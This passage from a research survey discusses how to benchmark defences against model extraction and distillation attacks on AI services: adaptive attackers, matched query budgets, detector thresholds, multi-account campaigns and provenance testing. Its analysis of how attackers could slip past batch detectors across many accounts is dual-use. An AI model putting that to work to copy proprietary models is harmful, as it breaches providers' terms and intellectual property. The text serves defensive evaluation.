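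Researchers also have no agreed unit for an attacker's strength. Libon and colleagues consider this the immediate obstacle for distillation defences, more than the lack of a stronger attack. An attacker with 1,000 queries and full probabilities may be stronger or weaker than one with 10,000 queries and labels only, depending on their data and starting models. Benchmark builders therefore choose their own combinations. *DistillGuard* and MEA-Bench appeared in the same year and used nearly the same surrogate, but one trained it on 10,000 answers and the other on 1,000, from different targets and prompts. They have no defence in common, so the results of one can't be used to confirm those of the other.

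Another problem with benchmarks based on commercial services is that the services change. Microsoft closed its emotion-recognition service, citing possible misuse, before Liang and colleagues could finish their experiments, so their results for one dataset lack figures for Microsoft. They also analysed recorded answers from 2020 to 2022. Between 2020 and 2021, the fidelity of the same attack on Microsoft's service rose by 5.9 points on one dataset, as much as the biggest average gain they found from semi-supervised learning. Researchers who tested a new method in 2021 against published figures from 2020 could have mistaken the change in the service for progress.

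Recorded answers only partly solve this problem. They stay the same for every researcher, but they cover only inputs someone has already sent, so they can't test an attack that generates its own queries. They may also lack detail. The recordings in MeBench contain only the top class's probability, so Liang and colleagues had to divide the remainder equally among the other classes.

Testing live services also raises legal and ethical problems. Oliynyk and colleagues explain that the law currently protects machine-learning models as trade secrets, and that an owner can lose this protection if the secret gets out. They warn that stealing a model, even for scientific purposes, may destroy the owner's intellectual property. The seriousness of this risk depends on the country and on whether a court would treat an approximate copy as a leak. Providers' terms of service forbid distillation, as *DistillGuard*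 notes, so a public leaderboard of attacks on a named service would encourage contributors to break a contract. Publishing attack code can also help people who want to steal models.

Liu and colleagues avoided these problems by attacking only open models that they served themselves, which made their tests less realistic. They also state that their benchmark is not permission to extract a model. Oliynyk and colleagues ask that tests on real services use a set-up that does not change during the experiment, and that researchers responsibly disclose any weakness they find. A provider could make this much easier by permitting researchers to attack a frozen version of its model, though it would have to accept that the results might be embarrassing.

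Laboratory targets stay the same, but they become outdated. Of the 47 papers on image classifiers in the 2025 review, 38 attack models trained on CIFAR-10 and 21 attack models trained on MNIST. All but two use at least one of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and only eight use the harder CIFAR-100. None attacks the newer architectures, such as vision transformers, that the reviewers name as leaders on CIFAR-10.

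Success on an easy dataset may not carry over to a harder one. The reviewers mention an attack by Milli and colleagues that queries the target with random noise and works on MNIST classifiers but not on CIFAR-10. Old datasets stay in use because researchers who move to a harder one can no longer compare their results with earlier work. Language benchmarks face the same problem. MEA-Bench's main experiments use models from 2024, while Anthropic's latest allegations concern services from 2026.

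Finally, a thorough extraction benchmark requires training many surrogate models. Testing six attacks against ten defences, with three query budgets and three repeats, takes 540 runs. The six defences that alter answers need 324 surrogates. The other four, which use query detection or lineage verification, leave answers unchanged and can share another 54. That makes 378 surrogates for a single pair of models, whereas the tables in MEA-Bench account for about 45. Adding a second pair would double the work, as would testing each defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

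### How adversarial examples got a standard

A standard may still be possible, since research on adversarial examples had similar troubles and got one. *RobustBench* (2020) benchmarks image classifiers meant to resist such examples. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for this purpose, with a curated leaderboard that scores every model under the same attack, AutoAttack.

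A shared limit on the size of the perturbation made this possible. For CIFAR-10, the usual rule allows the attacker to change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%. If ε is the limit and δ the change to a picture, then

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ},

where ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single value. A picture counts as correct only if no permitted change can make the classifier fail. One number, ε, therefore states what the attacker may do.

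Nobody can check every permitted change to a picture, so the benchmark also needed a strong common attack. AutoAttack combines several methods, and a picture counts as a failure if any of them succeeds. Every failure it finds is real, but it may miss others, so the measured score is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. That limit is close to the true value only if the attack is strong. The procedure also takes less computation than extraction, because it runs on a finished model and doesn't require training another.

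Extraction researchers could set a shared limit of their own more easily than it may seem. The figure of 8/255 is a convention, and it does not cover attackers who rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Researchers accepted it because agreeing on a rule mattered more than covering every attack. Extraction researchers could agree on, say, 10,000 calls to a text-only service, a public pool of prompts and a named starting model. They would need several such settings to cover different attackers, with separate results for each.

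A strong common attack will take longer to establish. In MEA-Bench, no attack leads on every measure. QEDKS has the highest fidelity and GAD does best on GSM8K, while SeqKD, the simplest method, comes within 0.02 points of the highest accuracy. A benchmark could run several attacks and keep the attacker's best result, as AutoAttack does for each image. But every added attack needs a training run for each defence and budget, and poorly chosen training settings can make a strong attack look weak.

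Even when a common attack is strong, defenders may design a method that stops it and little else. The adversarial-example defences that Libon and colleagues list failed once attackers adapted. A common extraction attack would still be useful as a minimum test that every defence must pass. But if it were as weak as the passive attacker in *DistillGuard*, a high place on the leaderboard would give providers false confidence.

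*RobustBench* lists only robust models, so readers can't see how much the protection reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* adds ordinary models for comparison and finds that the loss is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. An extraction benchmark would need to include the undefended target for the same reason, as well as the surrogate's score before the attack.

A shared benchmark could most easily start with image classifiers that return only labels. Organisers could publish a few fixed target models, give every attacker the same images and starting network, and report both accuracy and fidelity at several query limits. For language models, one procedure could cover all defences that alter answers, because researchers can judge each of them by retraining a surrogate. Query detectors would need a separate test with realistic customer traffic, most of which only the providers have. A 2026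 position paper by Kurmanji and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, proposes a similar division, with separate tests for collecting answers, training on a fixed set of them, detecting the attacker and intervening. The proposal has not yet produced experimental results.

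## A joint measure of attack success and defence cost

Even with a shared benchmark, researchers have to weigh how much a defence hinders attackers against how much it harms customers. Allouah and colleagues recommend judging defences jointly on how much an adaptive attacker can still extract, how much the answers cost to generate, and how good the released reasoning is. A joint measure of attack success and defence cost has seven requirements, and a study risks a different error for each one it ignores.

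### What a fair comparison requires

If an evaluation doesn't report how well the attacker's model performs without extraction, readers credit the attack with abilities the model already had, and a defence that removes everything the attack added can look useless. Suppose the attacker's model scores 60% without extraction, 62% after extraction from an undefended model, and 60% after extraction from a defended one. The defence has removed the attacker's whole gain, but a reader who doesn't know the first score sees only a 3% relative reduction.

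The baseline should be the best model the attacker could train without the target, which may be much better than the model the attacker downloaded. In the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone raised a Llama model from 12.1% to 24.3%. A study that used 12.1% as the baseline for an attack that includes reinforcement learning would attribute to the target 12 points that the attacker could have gained without it. The baseline model therefore needs the same inputs, starting weights and compute as the surrogate. For attacks that use a model's explanations, Oksuz and colleagues recommend a similar control, repeating the attack with predictions only and everything else fixed to measure what the explanations contributed.

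At each query budget, a study should use the highest score that any tested attack reaches. An average over attacks would make a defence look better for stopping the weak ones. Both the strongest attack and the effect of a defence may change with the budget. *DistillGuard*, which used a single dataset size, acknowledges that replacing some answers with wrong ones might work better or worse at other sizes.

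At least one of the attacks should adapt to the defence, because a passive test can overstate the protection. Allouah and colleagues show that such an attacker's best response to a fixed set of released answers is to multiply each answer's weight by exp(ηv), where v is the value of training on that answer and η is larger for an attacker who can be more selective. With η = 1, an answer worth one unit more than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. The rule applies to any defence that alters answers, but researchers must still choose how to estimate v.

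A study also has to state the interface profile, or a provider may rely on a result that does not apply to its own service. In the retest of antidistillation sampling, one extra input feature helped the attacker at every query budget. Libon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to retest a defence whenever its interface changes and to report results for several attackers.

Researchers should report capability and fidelity separately because a defence or countermeasure can affect one without the other, and an average would hide the difference. Liu and colleagues trained one surrogate on answers marked with GINSEW and another on paraphrases of them. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy (56.31% to 56.17%) but cut fidelity from 0.376 to 0.167.

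The comparison must include how much each defence degrades the service for legitimate users, since any provider can prevent extraction by returning nonsense. One solution is to hold all defences to the same limits on how much usefulness the target may lose, then compare the accuracy of the surrogates. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) does this for a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a protocol from ModelGuard, an earlier paper by Tang and colleagues.

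Finally, a study has to report its uncertainty, or chance differences will look like differences between defences. This matters more when the study reports only the strongest attack's score. If six attacks are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest of the six will exceed their true score by about 1.9 points on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest attack in one set of runs and measuring its score in another.

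### The surviving gain

One way to meet these requirements is to ask how much of the attacker's gain over the baseline survives the defence. The following measure is an original illustration, not a published standard. Let b be the baseline, s₀ the best surrogate's score without the defence, and s₁ the best surrogate's score with it. Then

surviving gain = max(0, s₁ − b) / (s₀ − b).

A value of 100% means the defence did not reduce the attacker's success, and 0% means the target's answers were worthless to the attacker. The formula has a minimum of zero because an attacker whose surrogate fell below the baseline would not use the answers, as Libon and colleagues point out.

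In this example, the target has 90% accuracy, the baseline is 60%, and the surrogate reaches 84% without a defence, a gain of 24 points over the baseline. For simplicity, this gain is the same for the passive and adaptive attackers. The provider can choose between two defences.

| Defence | Target's accuracy | Surrogate, passive attacker | Surrogate, adaptive attacker | Surviving gain, passive | Surviving gain, adaptive |
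|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 84% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 88% | 78% | 82% | 75% | 92% |
| B | 84% | 72% | 74% | 50% | 58% |

A simpler summary would be the number of points the surrogate loses for each point the target loses. In the passive test, this ratio is 3 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks higher. Against the adaptive attacker, it is 1 for A and 1.67 for B, so the ranking reverses.

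The ratio can mislead even when the attacker adapts. A defence that lowered the target's accuracy by 0.1 points and the surrogate's by 0.5 would have a ratio of 5, better than either A or B, but would leave the attacker with 98% of the gain. It is better to plot points of target accuracy lost on the horizontal axis and the adaptive attacker's surviving gain on the vertical axis. The undefended target is then at (0, 100%), A at (2, 92%) and B at (6, 58%). A protects very little, while B protects much more but loses three times as much target accuracy.

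To compare A and B at the same loss in the target's score, researchers would have to weaken B until the target scored 88%, then train new surrogates. They could not safely estimate the result by scaling B's existing figures, because a weaker B might leave so many answers intact that an attacker could ignore the damaged ones and keep nearly all of the gain. Scaling would assume that B, at a third of the loss in score, removes a third as much of the gain. On that assumption, 86% of the gain would survive and B would be better than A.

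Allouah and colleagues came close to comparing two real defences at equal cost. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling and Product-of-Experts both left the target at 82% accuracy. Without a defence, the surrogate reached 57%. If we assume a baseline of 30% only for this calculation, the surviving gains would be as follows.

| Defence | Passive attacker | Adaptive attacker | Generation time, relative to no defence |
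|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | 15% | 81% | 2.93 |
| Product-of-Experts | 33% | 70% | 1.64 |

Both defences remove most of the passive attacker's gain but leave most of the adaptive attacker's, so reporting only the passive results would mislead readers. A single horizontal axis is also not enough, as the last column shows. The defences reduce accuracy for customers by the same amount but require very different amounts of computing from the provider, so a study needs a separate plot for each important defence cost. Allouah and colleagues also had a language model grade the released reasoning against a rubric, and Product-of-Experts appeared to preserve its quality better.

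The measure depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline in the first example were 72% instead of 60% and every other score stayed the same, the surviving gain against the adaptive attacker would be 83% under A and 17% under B. Attackers with different data or computing power have different baselines, so researchers should calculate the surviving gain for each kind of attacker they consider.

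The surviving gain is also unreliable when the answers help the attacker only slightly. In the 24-point example, if all three scores have independent standard errors of one point, B's surviving gain has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the original gain were only two points, the same errors in the scores would make the percentage meaningless. The formula gives an absurd surviving gain of 333% for the Qwen experiment by Javaheri and colleagues, where the baseline after reinforcement learning was 40.3%, unaltered answers raised the score to 40.6%, and answers altered by the medium defence raised it to 41.3%. Researchers should therefore always report the original gain in points, and omit the percentage when that gain is not clearly larger than its uncertainty.

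The formula works for fidelity as well as capability. For fidelity, the baseline is the agreement between the target and the attacker's model before extraction. A defence can have a low surviving gain on one measure and a high one on the other, so the two belong on separate plots.

### Matching the attacker's queries to the customer's retries

A study that gives every attacker the same number of queries can overstate how well a defence works when that defence degrades the service. If a defence makes many answers wrong, an attacker who may ask each question only once will collect few correct ones. But legitimate customers will ask again when they get a wrong answer, and the provider has to let them. Libon and colleagues argue that an attacker has no reason to accept a stricter limit than these customers do, so they propose a *matched-utility budget*, which gives the attacker as many queries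 as a legitimate user would need to get correct answers from the degraded service.

Suppose the attacker has D prompts, and each call on prompt i has an independent probability aᵢ of producing a correct answer. A customer then needs 1/aᵢ calls on average to get one, so the matched-utility budget is

Q = 1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/a_D.

It is tempting to divide D by the target's average accuracy instead, but this understates the budget whenever some prompts are harder than others.

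For example, with the defence on, the target might answer 3,000 of 5,000 prompts correctly 90% of the time, another 1,500 prompts 50% of the time and the remaining 500 only 5% of the time. Its average accuracy would be 69.5%.

| Way of calculating the budget | Calls for 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| Divide by the average accuracy | 7,200 |
| Average the calls for prompts solved within 16 attempts | 8,800 |
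| Count every call, but give up on a prompt after 16 | 11,900 |
| Count every call, with no limit | 16,300 |

Libon and colleagues used the second method. In the example, about 220 of the hardest prompts remain unsolved after 16 attempts, so the average excludes the prompts that needed the most calls. Although nearly 96% of prompts are solved, the estimate is little more than half of the figure with no limit on attempts.

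The unlimited figure has a problem too, because more than 60% of its calls go to the 500 hardest prompts, and a single prompt that the target could never answer would make the budget infinite. Real customers eventually give up. A study could therefore limit the number of attempts, count the failed ones, and report how many prompts remain unsolved. This gives the third figure in the example.

In the retest of antidistillation sampling, this budget, estimated by interpolation, almost completely restored the surrogate's accuracy at the stronger settings. Allocating queries the same way made almost no difference when the target sampled its answers normally, which suggests that the extra calls helped the attacker mainly by undoing the defence. At a setting that badly damaged the service, even the low estimate of the budget exceeded four calls per prompt, the most that Libon and colleagues tested.

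The matched-utility budget makes it harder for a provider to gain protection just by damaging the service, because the attacker gets more queries as the service gets worse. It works best for tasks such as mathematics, where customers and attackers can check an answer. A customer who asks for an essay may not know whether to try again, and an attacker who can't recognise the good answers gains less from retries. The budget is a minimum for a serious attacker, who may be willing to buy many more queries than an ordinary customer.

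### Including detectors and provenance signals

Query detectors can limit how many answers an attacker gets without making individual answers worse. Researchers can measure how many queries the provider answers before it blocks the attacker, then train a surrogate on that many answers. If the surrogate in the example gained 18 points from those answers instead of 24, the surviving gain would be 75%. Researchers could plot this percentage on the same vertical axis as the results for defences that alter answers. The horizontal axis would show the share of ordinary customers wrongly blocked.

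A study must count queries across all the attacker's accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 involved about 24,000 accounts. If a provider had blocked each account after 100 queries, the attackers would still have received about 2.4 million answers. A study that reported only the 100 would make the detector look thousands of times more effective than it was. If the provider could recognise linked accounts and block them together, the total would be much smaller, so the test should include groups of accounts as well as single ones.

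The detectors tested by Liu and colleagues classify queries in batches of 50. A provider that answered queries as they arrived would therefore answer at least 50 from each account before it could block that account, or 1.2 million across 24,000 accounts. Two of the detectors flagged at most 5% of the batches from SeqKD, the simplest attack. At exactly 5%, an account would last 20 batches on average, and an attacker could send about 24 million queries from 24,000 accounts before losing them all.

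A stricter threshold would catch the attacker sooner but would also affect more customers. Liu and colleagues set their thresholds so that about 95% of ordinary batches should pass. If the other 5% raise false alarms, a provider that blocked accounts after one alarm would block ordinary customers about as quickly as it blocked SeqKD attackers.

Provenance defences need a different measure, because a provider can identify a copy without making it any worse. A useful measure would be the share of surrogates that the defence correctly attributes to the target at a fixed rate of false accusation, such as one in 1,000 independent models. For attacks that try to identify training records, Oksuz and colleagues similarly recommend reporting how many records the attack finds at a low false-positive rate.

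Fixing the rate of false accusations prevents a researcher from improving detection by accusing more innocent developers, but verifying that rate takes many models. A study that found no false accusations would need about 3,000 independent models to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. These should include relatives of the target that were never trained on its answers, since relatives are the most likely to resemble a copy. A study with far fewer models should report the larger error rate that its sample can support.

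Attackers may also rewrite the answers to remove the signal. Liu and colleagues point out that a lower detector score after rewriting counts as evasion only if training on the marked answers had first raised the score above that of an unmarked surrogate. Otherwise, there was no signal to remove. If rewriting did remove a signal, the study should also report the surviving gain of the surrogate trained on the rewritten answers, because hiding the answers' origin achieves little if the rewriting also ruins them.

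*Benchmarking Unauthorized Distillation Should Be Attack-Defense Co-Evaluation Under API Constraints* (Kurmanji, Au, Shen and Lane, June 2026), a position paper, proposes separate tests that would help researchers identify which part of an attack or defence affected the result. A provider would also need to test the whole sequence, because a detector that blocks some accounts changes which answers are available for training.

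### Estimating risk without an attack

Training surrogates for every combination of attack, defence and budget takes a lot of computing. In *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to compare classifiers' extraction risks without running an attack. They also argue that estimates based on existing attacks will be too low once better attacks appear.

They define a model's extraction risk as the highest fidelity an attack can reach, and assume an attacker with every advantage found in earlier studies of query-based attacks. This attacker receives full probabilities, has all the target's training inputs but not their labels, knows the architecture and starting weights, and can send unlimited queries.

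Zhang and colleagues use two indicators of risk. One is the target's accuracy, since more accurate targets tend to be easier to copy faithfully. The other, Model Recovery Complexity, measures the distance between the weight changes in the target and those in a surrogate. It comes from neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates a very wide network as a linear function of the change in its weights during training.

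The theory also gives an upper bound, the sum of three terms, on the share of inputs on which the surrogate and target disagree. The first term counts the training inputs on which the surrogate fails to favour the target's label by a chosen margin. The second grows with the complexity of what the target has learned, and the third allows for the limited size of the training set. With 50,000 training inputs and 95% confidence, the third term alone is at least 1.8 percentage points. For a target that attackers can copy with 97% fidelity, that would be more than half of the actual 3% disagreement.

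In tests with 16 architectures and five datasets, the method correctly identified the riskier of two models up to 89.58% of the time according to the paper's abstract, or 89.25% according to its introduction. Guessing would be right half the time. The figure depends partly on which models the researchers compare, because the target's accuracy alone is a good guide to which model is riskier when the two differ widely in accuracy. Model Recovery Complexity is meant for the harder cases, where the accuracies are similar. Zhang and colleagues report that it also tracks risk from weaker attackers, including those who receive only labels or lack the training data.

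A provider could use *MER-Inspector* to choose between architectures before releasing a classifier, when running many attacks would be impractical. The ranking cannot show whether a defence is worth its cost, because it does not measure how much an attacker would gain over a baseline. It also assumes unlimited queries, which removes the main benefit of a detector. A provider could also appear to reduce the risk by releasing a less accurate model, although its customers would then get worse predictions.

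### One score or several results

A provider eventually has to choose one defence or none, and doing so requires it to weigh protection against cost. A single score makes those weights explicit. Suppose the provider in the earlier example would lose H million dollars if an attacker kept the whole gain, and a proportional amount if the attacker kept part of it. Suppose also that each point of target accuracy is worth $1 million in sales. Against the adaptive attacker, the expected losses in millions are

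- H with no defence
- 0.917H + 2 with defence A
- 0.583H + 6 with defence B.

The provider should use no defence if H is below 14.4, and defence B if it is above. Defence A is never the best choice, because it beats having no defence only when H is above 24 and beats B only when H is below 12.

The passive results instead make A the best choice when H is between 8 and 16. A provider with H = 10 that relied on the passive test would install A, expecting to lose $9.5 million instead of $10 million. Against an adaptive attacker, it would lose about $11.2 million, which is worse than having no defence. A single score is useful here because it shows how much the error in the test would cost.

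The argument against using a single score as a common standard is that its weights hide value judgements. The $1 million per point covers lost sales, but not the harm to a student who learns from a wrong explanation or to a developer whom the provider falsely accuses. The provider might leave out both harms because other people bear them. The value of H also depends on the attacker's purpose and on who judges the harm. Libon and colleagues note that major providers describe distillation as a national-security risk as well as intellectual property theft. A government official might value preventing it much more than a company would.

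Even the assumption that harm is proportional to the surviving gain is a value judgement. If a copy were commercially useful only above 80% accuracy, defence A would fail completely, because the adaptive attacker reaches 82% against it, while defence B would succeed completely, because the attacker reaches only 74%. If the threshold were 70%, both would fail. A score based on percentages alone would hide these differences.

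Liu and colleagues did not give their ten defences a common score. They argue that one would obscure what each defence achieves and how it affects the surrogate's capability and fidelity. A provenance defence that identifies every copy might score the same as a perturbation that halves the attacker's gain, but a provider could not substitute one for the other. A company able to sue might prefer the provenance defence, which would be of little use against an attacker beyond the reach of the company's courts.

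Regulators or lawyers may also treat a good score as proof of protection, especially if it is reported without its query budget and interface profile. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence whose coverage is overstated could harm intellectual property protection more than having no defence, because it may discourage people from looking for a better one.

A shared standard should therefore require providers to report the separate results and the raw scores behind them, and let each provider choose its own weights. A provider that publishes a combined score should also publish its weights, so that a customer or regulator who values the harms differently can recalculate the score.
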